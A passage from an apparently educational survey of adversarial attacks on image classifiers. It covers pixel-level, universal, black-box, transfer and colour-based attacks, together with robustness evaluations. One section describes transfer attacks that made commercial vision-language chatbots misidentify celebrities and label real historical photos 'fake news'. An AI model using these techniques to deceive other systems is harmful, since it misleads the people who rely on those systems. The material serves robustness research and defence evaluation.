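They tried seven different losses. The best used the logits directly, instead of the probabilities that softmax computes from them:

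g(x′) = max( Z_other − Z_t , −κ )

Z_t is the logit of the target class, and Z_other is the highest logit among all other classes. If the target has a logit of 3 and the leading class has 7, the loss is 4. With κ = 0, the loss reaches zero when Z_t equals Z_other, and after that the optimiser can reduce the total only by shrinking δ. With κ = 20, the loss keeps falling until Z_t exceeds Z_other by 20, which gives a larger change and a more confident mistake.

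Cross-entropy, the usual choice at the time, also always succeeded on MNIST, but its changes were about 25% larger for random target classes. A loss based on the target's probability found an example in only 55% of cases. Near the original image, this probability is almost zero and almost flat, so c has to be very large for the optimiser to move at all. Once the probability starts to rise, the same c makes the size of the change irrelevant. Logits change much more evenly, so a single value of c can balance the loss against the size of the change throughout.

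The altered pixel values also have to stay between 0 and 1. An optimiser that simply clips them can get stuck, because once a value is far outside the range, small adjustments no longer affect the clipped image. Carlini and Wagner avoided this with a change of variable:

xᵢ + δᵢ = ½ (tanh(wᵢ) + 1)

Because tanh always lies between −1 and 1, wᵢ can take any value and the pixel stays valid. A wᵢ of 0 gives a pixel value of 0.5, and a wᵢ of 2 gives 0.98. This substitution mattered less than the choice of loss. Ordinary gradient steps, with the values projected back into range, worked about as well.

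The attacker must also choose c. On MNIST, the attack rarely succeeded when c was below 0.1. When c was above 1, it always succeeded but made larger changes than necessary. The attacker therefore uses a binary search to find the smallest c that works, rerunning the whole optimisation for each value. Finally, the attacker rounds the pixel values to whole brightness steps. The changes are so small that rounding can undo them. If it does, the attacker adjusts individual pixels until the image fools the network again.

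On ImageNet, the untargeted changes found by Carlini and Wagner's method had an average ℓ2 norm of 0.32, compared with 0.91 for DeepFool, so DeepFool had overestimated the distance to the decision boundary nearly threefold. Carlini and Wagner's method was typically 10 to 100 times slower than earlier ℓ2 attacks, but it took no more than a few minutes per image.

The ℓ∞ version of the attack needed another adjustment because this norm depends only on the largest change. Gradient descent reduces that change but lets another grow in its place. Carlini and Wagner instead penalised every change above a threshold, and lowered the threshold by a tenth each time the attack succeeded. With random target classes on ImageNet, the attack needed a maximum change of 0.006 on average, or about one and a half brightness steps. The basic iterative method needed 0.01, so the improvement over earlier work was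 smaller for this norm.

### Breaking defensive distillation

Carlini and Wagner developed the attack to test defensive distillation, which had seemed to reduce the success rate of attacks from 95% to 0.5%. To use this defence, a developer trains a network with its logits divided by a constant T, the temperature, before softmax. The developer then trains a second network of the same design, at the same temperature, to reproduce the first one's probabilities, and sets T back to 1 when the second network goes into use.

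Training at T = 100 divides the logits by 100, so the network learns to produce logits roughly 100 times larger. Without the division, softmax gives one class a probability of almost exactly 1, and the gradient becomes so small that a computer rounds it to zero. This left L-BFGS and DeepFool without a usable gradient. But the boundaries between classes had hardly moved, and a loss computed from the logits avoids the zero gradient because it doesn't use softmax.

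Carlini and Wagner's attacks succeeded on every image they tried against distilled networks. Distillation raised the average ℓ2 change for a random target from 1.76 to 2.2 on MNIST, and from 0.33 to 0.60 on CIFAR-10. They concluded that the defence added almost no value, although it nearly doubled the very small distance on CIFAR-10. Varying the distillation temperature between 1 and 100 on MNIST had no effect on the distance.

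Carlini and Wagner also broke the defence without using the distilled network's gradients. They built examples on an ordinary MNIST network with a large κ, then tested them on other networks. Nearly all transferred to a second ordinary network once κ reached about 20, and to a distilled one at κ = 40. They recommended both tests for any new defence.

### Changing as few pixels as possible

In *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings*, Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015) kept the number of changed pixels small by choosing them greedily. For each pixel, they calculated two derivatives: α, the rate at which the target class's score rises as the pixel gets brighter, and β, the same rate for the other classes' combined score. The attack ranks pixels with a positive α and a negative β by α × |β|. The resulting grid of numbers is called a saliency map.

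Very few single pixels meet both conditions, so the attack tests pairs. Suppose one pixel has α = 5 and β = 0.1, and another has α = −0.5 and β = −6. Neither qualifies alone, but their sums, α = 4.5 and β = −5.9, meet both conditions. The attack sets the best pair to full brightness, recalculates the map and repeats the process until the network predicts the target class or the attack reaches its limit on changed pixels.

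Papernot and colleagues changed at most 14.5% of the pixels in MNIST images and made the classifier output the chosen class in 97.1% of 270,000 attempts. The successful examples changed an average of 32 of the 784 pixels, only slightly fewer than the number that misled people in the hand-edited digits of Sharif and colleagues. Darkening pixels instead of brightening them worked only 64.7% of the time. Human participants correctly identified 95.3% of unaltered digits, about 90% of digits with up to 14.29% of their pixels changed, and 71% of digits with more pixels changed.

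Checking every pair is only practical for small images. A photograph of 299 by 299 pixels in three colours would require about 2³⁶ comparisons at each step. Carlini and Wagner instead started with an ℓ2 attack that could change every pixel, restored the pixel that contributed least, and ran the attack again on the rest. They repeated this until the attack failed. For random targets on CIFAR-10, they needed to change 13 pixels on average, while the saliency-map attack needed at least 58. On ImageNet they needed 410, less than half a percent of the image.

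*σ-zero* (2024) replaced the count of changed values with a smooth approximation that an attacker can minimise by gradient descent. The count itself gives no gradient to follow, because it jumps by one as soon as a value changes.

### Changing one pixel

Su, Vargas and Sakurai (2017), in *One Pixel Attack for Fooling Deep Neural Networks*, changed only a single pixel. They described each change by the pixel's two coordinates and its new red, green and blue values. They chose all five numbers with differential evolution, a search method that needs the classifier's output probabilities but not its gradients.

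The search starts with 400 random candidates. It makes each new one by taking three existing candidates at random and adding half the difference between two of them to the third. If their horizontal positions are 20, 14 and 10, for example, the new position is 10 + 0.5 × (20 − 14) = 13. Each new candidate replaces an old one if it fools the classifier better. The search runs for up to 100 rounds. Successful attacks on the networks in the main experiments took between 12,400 and 25,600 evaluations on average.

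Su and colleagues reported these success rates for untargeted attacks:

| Network | Kaggle version of CIFAR-10 | Original CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| All-convolutional network | 68.7% | 22.6% |
| Network in Network | 72.9% | 35.2% |
| VGG16 | 63.5% | 31.4% |

The lower figures, from the original data, are more informative than the better-known higher ones from the Kaggle version. The Kaggle version contains rotated, blurred and noisy copies, and the team included images that the networks already misclassified. On the original data, they attacked only images that the networks had classified correctly. On ImageNet, changing one pixel made AlexNet misclassify 16% of 150 images.

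Choosing the pixel well mattered more for some networks than for others. Random pixels in random colours, with the same number of evaluations, fooled the all-convolutional network on 49.7% of the Kaggle images but VGG16 on only 15.6%. On average, the changes moved each colour channel of the chosen pixel by 123 to 158 brightness levels out of 255, which can leave a visible dot in an image of 32 by 32 pixels.

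Su and colleagues argued that their results weaken the linear explanation, in which many tiny changes add up to fool a network. The results do show that networks can be fooled in other ways. But a change of half the brightness range isn't tiny, and if each pixel has only a small share of the influence, we would expect the lower success rate seen on larger images. *Understanding the One-Pixel Attack* (2019) treats vulnerability to one-pixel attacks and vulnerability to ordinary attacks as separate weaknesses, since a network may have either one without the other.

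Nine years later, there is still little evidence about how one-pixel attacks affect modern classifiers. *A Comprehensive Review of One-Pixel Attack* (Morshed, Islam and colleagues, 2026) covers 32 studies published up to February 2026. Most used MNIST, CIFAR-10 or similarly simple images, and nearly all tested older convolutional networks. Almost none reported standardised results for vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and relate them to each other, or for the image encoder of CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with captions. Morshed and colleagues stress that this gap doesn't mean the newer designs are safe. They also warn against ranking attacks by their published success rates, because the studies used different data, networks and rules.

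Later versions of the attack are much faster. RISOPA, for example, runs 57 times as fast as differential evolution but needs partial access to the model. Defences have also improved, and the review lists a denoising method that stopped 98.6% of one-pixel attacks on CIFAR-10. *GreedyPixel* (2025) gives some indication of how transformers cope with pixel-by-pixel attacks. It alters multiple pixels, one at a time, and kept a high success rate against a vision transformer. With a limited number of queries, it was less effective on ImageNet than on CIFAR-10 because it could test only some of the pixels.

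### One pattern for many images

All these attacks compute a new change for each image. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, looked for a single pattern v that changes the prediction for most images:

‖v‖ₚ ≤ ξ, with F(x + v) ≠ F(x) for at least a fraction 1 − δ of images

Here ξ is the budget and δ is the fraction of images on which the pattern may fail. The algorithm builds v up gradually from a set of training images:

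1. Start with v = 0.
2. Add v to the next image. If the prediction has already changed, move on.
3. Otherwise, use DeepFool to find the smallest extra change that would alter the prediction, and add it to v.
4. Project v back inside the budget, as in PGD.
5. Go through the images again until v fools the network on enough of them.

The repetition is necessary because a change made for one image, or the projection after it, can spoil the pattern for an earlier image.

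Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues built their patterns from 10,000 ImageNet images, allowing each pixel value to change by up to 10 brightness levels out of 255. They added the patterns to 50,000 new images and tried each pattern on networks other than the one it was built for.

| Network used to build the pattern | Fooling rate on that network | Fooling rate on five others |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-F | 93.7% | 42–72% |
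| CaffeNet | 93.3% | 40–74% |
| ResNet-152 | 84.0% | 46–51% |
| GoogLeNet | 78.9% | 39–46% |
| VGG-16 | 78.3% | 56–73% |
| VGG-19 | 77.8% | 54–74% |

The fooling rate is the share of images whose predicted label changes. It differs from an error rate because the original prediction may already have been wrong. A pattern built from only 500 images, fewer than the number of classes, changed more than 30% of GoogLeNet's predictions.

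To explain this, the team compared the patterns with random noise. On CaffeNet, noise with an ℓ2 norm of 2,000 changed 10% of predictions, while a universal pattern of the same size changed 85%. If the decision boundaries near different images pointed in unrelated directions, no fixed pattern should do much better than noise. The team therefore collected the smallest adversarial change for each of many images and found that most of these changes were close to mixtures of a small set of shared directions. A random mixture of the 100 most important directions changed the predictions for 38% of new images, and the algorithm does better because it looks for the best mixture.

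Classifiers also tended to assign the altered images to a few "dominant" classes, although the attack did not target any particular class. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues suggest that these classes occupy large regions of the space of possible images, which makes them easy to reach from many different images.

Training against the patterns helped only slightly. After five further passes through the data with universal patterns added to half of the images, a new pattern still fooled VGG-F on 76.2% of images. Repeating the procedure did not help further. One difficulty is that a network has many such patterns. Processing the training images in different orders produced patterns almost at right angles to each other.

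A universal pattern is faint and covers the whole picture, whereas an adversarial patch is conspicuous but covers only part of it. An attacker can compute either one in advance and apply it to new images without further optimisation.

Recent universal attacks can also aim for a chosen class without access to the target model. *One Surrogate to Fool Them All* (2025) builds its patterns using a public CLIP model, a text description of the desired class and a set of unrelated images. In tests on 85 models, the highest success rates on four datasets ranged from 85.1% to 99.4% against classifiers with ordinary training. The patterns also worked on commercial image search engines and on chatbots that accept pictures, succeeding up to 84% of the time. *X-Transfer Attacks* (2025) examines the same weakness in CLIP itself. Many newer systems use CLIP's image encoder, so a pattern that fools the encoder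 may also affect them.

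## Pixel attacks when gradients are missing or misleading

Companies that sell image recognition usually keep their classifiers' weights secret, so outsiders can't compute the gradients. Even an attacker who has the weights may find that the gradient is zero or points in an unhelpful direction. In either case, the attacker can build the example on another model and rely on it to fool the target too, estimate the gradient from the target's scores, or search without any gradient.

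### Training a substitute

Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, attacked classifiers that returned nothing but a label. They trained a substitute network to imitate the target, then ran ordinary gradient attacks on the substitute. For a digit classifier, the attacker might begin with ten images of each digit and proceed as follows:

1. Submit every image in the set to the target and record its labels.
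2. Train the substitute on these labels.
3. For each image x, create a new image x + λ · sign(∇ₓs(x)), where s is the substitute's output for the label that the target gave and λ is a step size.
4. Add the new images to the set and repeat.

In the third step, the attacker looks for images where the substitute's output is changing, because more labels are most needed there. When Papernot and colleagues queried the target with random noise instead, the substitute failed to learn.

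The set doubles in every round, so 100 images become 6,400 after six rounds. *Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016) describes a version that reduces the number of queries by switching to a fixed number of new images per round. For example, three doublings followed by three rounds of 400 new images require 2,000 queries.

Papernot and colleagues tested the method on models that three online services had trained for them without revealing the details. MetaMind's model misclassified 84.24% of the adversarial examples, Amazon's 96.19% and Google's 88.94%. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) points out that only the substitute has to be differentiable, so the method also works against models without gradients, such as decision trees.

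### Making examples transfer better

An attacker who already has a similar model, such as a public ImageNet classifier, can use it as the surrogate without querying the target. But the basic iterative method tends to overfit the surrogate, finding changes that exploit its particular weights and have little effect on other networks.

Momentum reduces this problem. The attacker keeps a running total g of past gradients and follows its sign:

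gᵗ⁺¹ = μ · gᵗ + ∇ₓL(xᵗ) / ‖∇ₓL(xᵗ)‖₁

xᵗ⁺¹ = Π(xᵗ + α · sign(gᵗ⁺¹))

Here μ sets how much of the old total to keep. Dividing each gradient by its ℓ1 norm, the sum of its absolute values, gives every gradient the same weight. Suppose μ is 1 and the scaled gradients for one pixel value are 3, −1 and 2, in some small unit. The basic method would reverse direction at the second step, but the attack with momentum keeps going the same way because its running totals are 3, 2 and 4.

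Attackers also transform the image before computing each gradient. The diverse inputs method randomly resizes the image and pads it back to a fixed size. Other methods shift the image, scale its brightness or blend in a faint picture from another class. A change that depends on how the surrogate processes one exact version of the image will often fail on the transformed versions, so the transformations favour changes that work more generally.

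Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, compared more than a hundred transfer attacks under one protocol. They used 1,000 ImageNet-style images, an ℓ∞ limit of 16/255 and, for most tests, ResNet-50 as the surrogate. The table shows how often some of the untargeted attacks caused a wrong prediction. The average covers three other convolutional networks and four vision transformers, all trained normally.

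| Attack | ResNet-50 (surrogate) | VGG-16 | ViT, a transformer | Average of seven ordinary targets | Adversarially trained target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 49.2% | 54.6% | 11.9% | 28.5% | 40.0% |
| Basic iterative method | 99.6% | 36.5% | 7.5% | 19.6% | 39.7% |
| With momentum | 99.9% | 57.9% | 14.5% | 34.3% | 40.6% |
| With momentum and diverse inputs | 98.7% | 71.0% | 27.5% | 50.9% | 41.4% |
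| MEF | 99.3% | 95.3% | 68.4% | 86.7% | 47.6% |
| OPS | 99.8% | 98.8% | 90.6% | 96.5% | 60.9% |

MEF looks for a region where the loss is high for all nearby images, instead of a single sharp peak. OPS averages over many random transformations and small random changes. Using several surrogates also helps. The momentum attack's success rate on ViT rose from 14.5% to 32.2% with four convolutional networks instead of one.

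These results suggest that pixel changes can transfer between ordinary classifiers much better than older attacks indicated. However, the limit on pixel changes was four times the 4/255 that RobustBench uses for ImageNet. The figures for the adversarially trained classifier are also hard to interpret, because the success rate counts every wrong prediction, including those on images the classifier would have misclassified without an attack. Such errors probably account for most of the 40% in the first four rows.

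Wang and colleagues found that several newer methods did worse than older ones left out of the original comparisons. Many of the best attacks compute multiple gradients per step, so part of their advantage comes from extra computation.

Targeted transfer is much harder. L2T, which learns which transformations to combine at each step, had the highest average success rate, with 80.5% on VGG-16 and 41.5% on ViT after 300 steps. It succeeded only 0.2% of the time against the adversarially trained classifier. OPS reached 45.2% against that classifier but 13.0% on ViT.

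### Transfer to vision-language models

A vision-language model takes an image and a question and answers in words. It has no fixed list of classes, so an attacker usually chooses a target image or phrase instead of a target label. Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026), in *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, used several public CLIP models as surrogates. Each has an encoder e that turns an image into a list of numbers, its embedding. They looked for

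the x′ that maximises Σ sim(e(x′), e(target)), with ‖x′ − x‖∞ ≤ ε

where the sum runs over the encoders and sim is the cosine similarity, which is 1 when two embeddings point the same way. They solved this with projected gradient descent and random image transformations, deliberately avoiding newer attacks.

In one experiment, researchers altered eight photographs of historical events by up to 8/255 per pixel value so that their embeddings would match that of the text "fake news". They then asked six models, five times per photograph, whether the event was real. Grok 4.2 called the events fake in 97.5% of its answers, GPT 5.4 in 67.5% and Claude Opus 4.6 in 37.5%.

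In a larger test, Zhang and colleagues altered photographs of ten celebrities to make models mistake each one for each of the others. The four models that identified people at all failed to name the right person in 84–96% of the 90 cases. They named the intended wrong person in only 22–54%, so untargeted attacks again transferred better than targeted ones. Pictures containing prominent text were harder to disguise, probably because the models could still read the words. For a photograph of a medicine box, the researchers had to raise the limit to 32/255.

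*One Attack to Fool Them All* (Nie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) observed that surrogates and commercial-style models often represent images more similarly in the layers just before the last than in the last layer. Its attack therefore matches the target in several late layers. It also randomly switches off parts of the surrogates during the attack. The average success rate was 77.1% on ten commercial models, including GPT-5.4, Claude 4.6 and Gemini 3.1. Two earlier attacks using the same surrogates reached 36.2% and 44.0%, and the strongest earlier attack was 11.6 points behind. Making the models reason for longer did not reliably lower the success rate.

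*Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (2026) gives individual examples of similar failures in GPT-5, Gemini 3.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. In one, all three describe an altered picture of a panda as a dog. Small pixel changes computed on public models therefore still affect large commercial systems whose weights are secret.

### Estimating the gradient from scores

If the target returns its scores, an attacker can measure the slope of the loss directly. To do this for one pixel value, the attacker raises it slightly, lowers it slightly and compares the results:

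∂L/∂xᵢ ≈ (L(x + h·uᵢ) − L(x − h·uᵢ)) / 2h

where uᵢ changes only value i and h is small. This takes two queries per value, or 301,056 queries for a single gradient of a 224 by 224 colour image.

The attacker can use fewer queries by changing all the values at once in a random direction and measuring the slope along it. Averaging many such directions, each multiplied by its slope, gives a rough gradient. The attacker can also reduce the number of unknowns by dividing the image into tiles and changing all the pixels in a tile together. With tiles 16 pixels wide, the same image has 588 numbers to estimate instead of 150,528.

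### Square Attack

Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019), in *Square Attack*, did away with gradient estimates altogether. Their method makes random changes and keeps those that help. It relies on the observation that successful ℓ∞ changes usually move almost every value by the full ε, up or down, so the attacker only has to search over signs. The loss is the correct class's score minus the highest other score, and the attack tries to push it below zero:

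1. **Start with stripes.** Cover the image with vertical stripes one pixel wide. In each stripe, shift each colour channel by ε or −ε at random.
2. **Choose a square.** Pick a random position for a square that covers a fraction p of the image.
3. **Recolour it.** For each colour channel, add either 2ε or −2ε to every value in the square. Then clip the values so that none is more than ε from the original or outside the valid range. Apart from values near 0 or 1, the whole square is now shifted by ε or −ε in each channel.
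4. **Query the classifier.** Keep the new image if the loss has fallen, and otherwise go back to the previous one.
5. **Repeat** steps 2 to 4 until the prediction is wrong or the queries run out, using smaller squares as the search goes on.

The fraction p starts at 0.05, which gives a square 50 pixels wide in a 224 by 224 image. With a limit of 10,000 queries, p halves after 10, 50, 200 and 1,000 queries. It halves four more times by query 8,000, which leaves a square 3 pixels wide.

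Andriushchenko and colleagues compared it with other attacks on 1,000 ImageNet images, with ε = 0.05 and at most 10,000 queries per image. Bandits estimates gradients and SignHunter searches for their signs. Each cell gives the failure rate, then the average number of queries per successful attack.

| Attack | Inception v3 | ResNet-50 | VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bandits | 3.4%, 957 | 1.4%, 727 | 2.0%, 394 |
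| SignHunter | 1.0%, 471 | 0.1%, 129 | 0.3%, 95 |
| Square Attack | 0.3%, 197 | 0.0%, 73 | 0.0%, 31 |

On VGG-16 the median number of queries was one, so the stripes alone fooled the model on at least half of the images. The attack's ℓ2 version was less effective. On Inception v3 it failed on 7.1% of images and needed 1,100 queries on average when it succeeded.

The shape of the changes matters because a convolutional network processes an image through small square windows, and a change has the most effect on a window that it fills completely. If the windows are 3 by 3 pixels and the attacker may change 36 pixels, a 6 by 6 square fills 16 windows, a 4 by 9 rectangle fills 14, and a 2 by 18 strip fills none. On ResNet-50, replacing the squares with the same number of scattered pixels raised the average number of queries from 73 to 339.

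### Searching with labels alone

Some services return only the predicted class. An attacker then usually learns nothing from small changes to the original image, because the label stays the same. The Boundary Attack, which Brendel, Rauber and Bethge presented in 2018, avoids this by starting from an image that the classifier already gets wrong, such as random noise. It takes a random step that stays about the same distance from the original, then a small step towards the original, and keeps the result only if the prediction is still wrong. Over many steps, the image moves along the class boundary and looks more and more like the original. HopSkipJump, a later attack, uses the labels of random points around the boundary to estimate the direction perpendicular to it, so it needs fewer trial-and-error steps.

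### When the gradient misleads

Some defences, such as defensive distillation, make gradients useless without making the classifier much more robust, an effect known as gradient masking. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) re-examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a major machine-learning conference. Seven relied on gradient masking, and new attacks defeated six of these completely and the seventh partly.

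One of the six was thermometer encoding, which replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros. With ten levels, 0.66 becomes 1111110000. A tiny change to the pixel usually leaves this code the same, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere. Athalye and colleagues used the real encoding for predictions but replaced its sudden jumps with smooth ramps when computing the gradient. At ε = 0.031, the attack reduced accuracy from the reported 50% to 0%. For a version that also used adversarial training, accuracy fell from 80% to 30%, lower than with adversarial training alone.

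Another defence randomly resized and padded each image before classifying it. Its inventors' strongest attack reduced accuracy to 32.8%, and they thought it computationally impossible for an attack to account for many more of the random choices. Expectation over transformation, a method that samples some of these choices at every step and follows the average gradient, later reduced accuracy to 0%.

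Defense-GAN, which used a generative model to rebuild MNIST digits before classification, held up best, and the attack on it succeeded only 45% of the time. The two defences that did not mask gradients were both forms of adversarial training, and Athalye and colleagues could not disprove the claims made for either.

They also listed five warning signs of masking:

- A one-step attack works better than an iterative one.
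- A black-box attack works better than a white-box one.
- An attack with no limit on the size of the change sometimes fails.
- Random sampling finds adversarial examples that gradient attacks miss.
- A larger budget does not increase the success rate.

Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) argue in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that the absence of these signs doesn't prove a defence is sound, because the list doesn't cover every case of masking. Other researchers had begun to treat their absence as proof. Popovic and colleagues were particularly concerned with defences that add random noise inside the network.

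Adversarial training can also mask gradients if the attacker uses a different norm from the one used in training. Mądry and colleagues trained an MNIST network against ℓ∞ changes, and Andriushchenko and colleagues attacked it with ℓ2 changes of up to 2.5. The network's accuracy was 69.2% under projected gradient descent with one random start, 36.0% with 100 starts, and 2.4% under Square Attack.

### AutoAttack

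Masking made published robustness figures hard to trust, since each team chose and tuned its own attacks. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, proposed AutoAttack, which runs four attacks with fixed settings:

- **APGD with cross-entropy** is projected gradient descent with an automatic step size. The step starts at 2ε and halves whenever progress slows, and the search then resumes from the best image so far.
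- **APGD with the DLR loss** is the same algorithm with a loss that does not depend on the scale of the logits. It tries nine target classes.
- **FAB** looks for the smallest change that crosses a class boundary, also trying nine targets.
- **Square Attack** uses no gradients and makes up to 5,000 queries.

DLR stands for difference of logits ratio. Its untargeted form is

−(Z_correct − Z_other) / (Z₁ − Z₃)

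where Z_other is the highest logit among the wrong classes, and Z₁ and Z₃ are the highest and third-highest logits overall. If the logits are 9, 5 and 1 and the first belongs to the correct class, the loss is −(9 − 5)/(9 − 1) = −0.5. Multiplying all the logits by 100 leaves it at −0.5, whereas the gradient of cross-entropy would round to zero.

An image counts as correctly classified only if all four attacks fail on it. The next table gives accuracy under each attack for three CIFAR-10 classifiers: the adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues, and the defences of Atzmon and colleagues (2019) and Xiao and colleagues (2020).

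| Classifier | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, DLR | FAB | Square Attack | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues | 44.8% | 44.3% | 44.8% | 53.1% | 44.0% |
| Atzmon and colleagues | 79.7% | 41.2% | 40.7% | 48.0% | 40.2% |
| Xiao and colleagues | 40.0% | 32.3% | 79.3% | 20.4% | 18.5% |

The cross-entropy attack barely worked on the second classifier, whose clean accuracy is 81.3%, and FAB did not work at all on the third. A researcher who used only one of these attacks could have overestimated robustness by 40 to 60 percentage points.

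Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 classifiers without random components. Accuracy under attack was lower than the original papers reported for all but one, where the difference was 0.03 points. The drop was more than 10 points for 13 classifiers and more than 30 for eight. Accuracy fell from 64.25% to zero for one MNIST defence and from 66.9% to 26.9% for one on CIFAR-10. It fell by only three points for the network of Mądry and colleagues. In nine further tests of randomised defences, accuracy was always lower than reported, by more than 10 points in seven.

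Croce and Hein recommend AutoAttack as a minimum test. Its four attacks are fixed, so a developer could design a defence that defeats them but not other attacks. Athalye and colleagues advise developers to finish by testing each defence with an attack designed to break that particular defence.

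## Changing colour, weather and appearance across the whole image

An attack that chooses each pixel value separately has to keep the changes small, because large ones look like noise. An attacker can change the values much more by applying one rule to the whole image, such as making every red more orange, because a person still sees the same objects in different colours. These attacks usually have no ℓp limit, so they need another constraint to keep the image recognisable.

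### Shifting hue and saturation

People name objects by their shape more than by their colour. In *Semantic Adversarial Examples*, Hosseini and Poovendran used this observation to design an attack that changes only colour. They first converted each image from red, green and blue to three other numbers per pixel. Hue is the position on the colour wheel, running from red at 0 through green and blue back to red at 1. Saturation runs from 0 for grey to 1 for the most vivid colour. Value is the largest of the red, green and blue values and roughly measures brightness. The attack shifts every pixel by the same two amounts:

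new hue = (old hue + δ_H) mod 1

new saturation = old saturation + δ_S, clipped to between 0 and 1

new value = old value

A dull red pixel (0.8, 0.2, 0.2) has hue 0, saturation 0.75 and value 0.8. A hue shift of one third turns it green, (0.2, 0.8, 0.2). This changes its red and green channels by 0.6 each, 19 times the usual limit of 8/255. The image's edges and shading mostly survive because each pixel's value stays the same.

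With only two numbers to choose, the attacker doesn't need gradients. The attack tries up to 1,000 random shifts per image and stops at the first wrong prediction. It begins with a saturation shift of zero and widens the range with each trial, because large shifts leave the image grey or garish. Hosseini and Poovendran measured these accuracies on CIFAR-10:

| Classifier | Ordinary images | Colour-shifted images |
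|---|---|---|
| VGG16 with ordinary training | 93.6% | 5.7% |
| Adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues | 87.3% | 8.4% |
| VGG16 trained on colour-shifted images too | 89.9% | 69.1% |

The first trial, which changes only the hue, fooled VGG16 on more than 14% of the images. The targeted version succeeded 35.4% of the time. Training against small pixel changes did very little to protect Mądry and colleagues' network from large colour changes.

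This attack suits CIFAR-10 because changing a truck's colour doesn't change its correct label. Colour matters more on ImageNet, which has separate classes for lemons and oranges.

*Towards Compositional Adversarial Robustness* (2022) replaces the random search with gradient steps and applies them to brightness and contrast as well as hue and saturation.

### One smooth map for every colour

Laidlaw and Feizi (2019), in *Functional Adversarial Attacks*, allowed different colours to move in different ways. Their attack, ReColorAdv, looks for a function f that turns each colour into a nearby one, and applies it to every pixel:

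(x₁, …, xₙ) → (f(x₁), …, f(xₙ))

The function f takes a pixel's colour but not its position, so pixels that start with the same colour must end with the same colour. For example, an image might have two dull red pixels (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) and one blue pixel (0.2, 0.3, 0.7). If f adds 0.1 to the red value of dull red and leaves blue unchanged, both red pixels become (0.7, 0.2, 0.2).

This can cost the attacker a lot. Suppose the loss has a slope of 5 with respect to the first pixel's red value. The table shows the approximate increase in the loss for two possible slopes at the second pixel:

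| Attack | Second slope is −4 | Second slope is 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Separate changes of up to 0.03 | 0.03 × (5 + 4) = 0.27 | 0.03 × (5 + 4) = 0.27 |
| One colour map, changes of up to 0.1 | 0.1 × (5 − 4) = 0.1 | 0.1 × (5 + 4) = 0.9 |

The colour map does better only when the slopes agree. But it keeps a uniformly red wall a single colour, so a person tolerates a larger change.

Laidlaw and Feizi store f as a grid of points in colour space. The attacker chooses a new colour for each grid point, and the colours in between follow by interpolation. The full problem is

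minimise L_adv(f) + λ Σ ‖(f(g) − g) − (f(h) − h)‖₂, with each channel of f(g) within ε of g

L_adv is a loss on the logits, adapted from Carlini and Wagner, that falls as the correct class's lead shrinks. The sum runs over pairs of neighbouring grid points, g and h, and penalises differences in their movement. If g moves by (0.05, 0, 0) and h by (0.02, 0, 0.04), their movements differ by (0.03, 0, −0.04), a vector of length 0.05, which is added to the sum. The attack sets λ to 0.05, runs 300 steps of projected gradient descent and keeps the best result.

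In red, green and blue, the grid has 25 points per side, which gives the attacker 46,875 numbers to adjust, about 15 times as many as a CIFAR-10 image contains. Many of these numbers have no effect on a given picture because no pixel has a colour near their grid points. The attack is therefore restricted less by the number of parameters than by the smoothness penalty and the requirement that pixels of the same colour change in the same way. When the grid was too fine along the brightness axis, the attack could turn the light parts of a white car green and the dark parts purple. *Semantically Adversarial Learnable Filters* (2020) describes a simpler alternative called ACE, which adjusts colours with a curve made of a few straight pieces.

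Laidlaw and Feizi also ran the attack in CIELUV, a colour space in which colours the same distance apart look about equally different to people. This version produced fewer visible artefacts than the RGB version and fooled classifiers more often. The next table gives the accuracy of CIFAR-10 classifiers under the CIELUV attack, ℓ∞ noise of up to 8/255, and both together. TRADES is another method of training against small pixel changes.

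| Training | No attack | Colour map | ℓ∞ noise | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 92.2% | 3.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Against colour maps | 88.7% | 45.8% | 5.7% | 0.9% |
| Against ℓ∞ noise | 84.8% | 50.6% | 30.6% | 8.9% |
| Against both | 88.5% | 19.5% | 7.5% | 5.2% |
| TRADES | 84.4% | 59.2% | 53.6% | 22.0% |

The colour map was the weaker attack on all five networks, but adding it to the noise made the attack much more effective on every network with some resistance. Training against noise also protected well against colour maps, even better than training on colour maps did. The 8.4% accuracy under hue shifts need not contradict this, because ReColorAdv keeps each colour close to the original, whereas a hue shift can turn red into green. An ordinary network that converted images to greyscale still fell from 88.3% to 4.1% accuracy, because the map can change brightness too.

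Laidlaw and Feizi proved that combining a colour change across the whole image with small changes to individual pixels can produce images that neither attack can produce alone. For example, an attacker might be allowed to darken the whole image by up to 10% and then change each pixel by up to 0.03. If two grey pixels both start at 0.8, darkening can lower both to 0.72, and a per-pixel change can then raise the first to 0.75. Neither attack could produce this result alone, because per-pixel changes can lower a pixel only to 0.77 and darkening keeps the two pixels equal.

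### Recolouring some regions more than others

*ColorFool* (Shamsabadi, Sanchez-Matilla and Cavallaro, 2019) changes some parts of an image's colour more than others, because a purple wall can look normal but a purple face doesn't. It finds these parts with a segmentation network, which labels the region that each pixel belongs to. The attack leaves people unchanged, limits the colours of vegetation, water and sky, and lets everything else take any colour.

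The attack works in Lab, a colour space with one axis for lightness, one from green to red (a) and one from blue to yellow (b). It never changes lightness. Negative values of a are greenish, so the attack keeps the a values of grass between −128 and 0 to stop it turning red. If the grass in a photograph has a values between −40 and −10, the attack may shift them by anything from −88 to +10. The b values of grass must stay on the yellow side, while water and sky must stay greenish and bluish.

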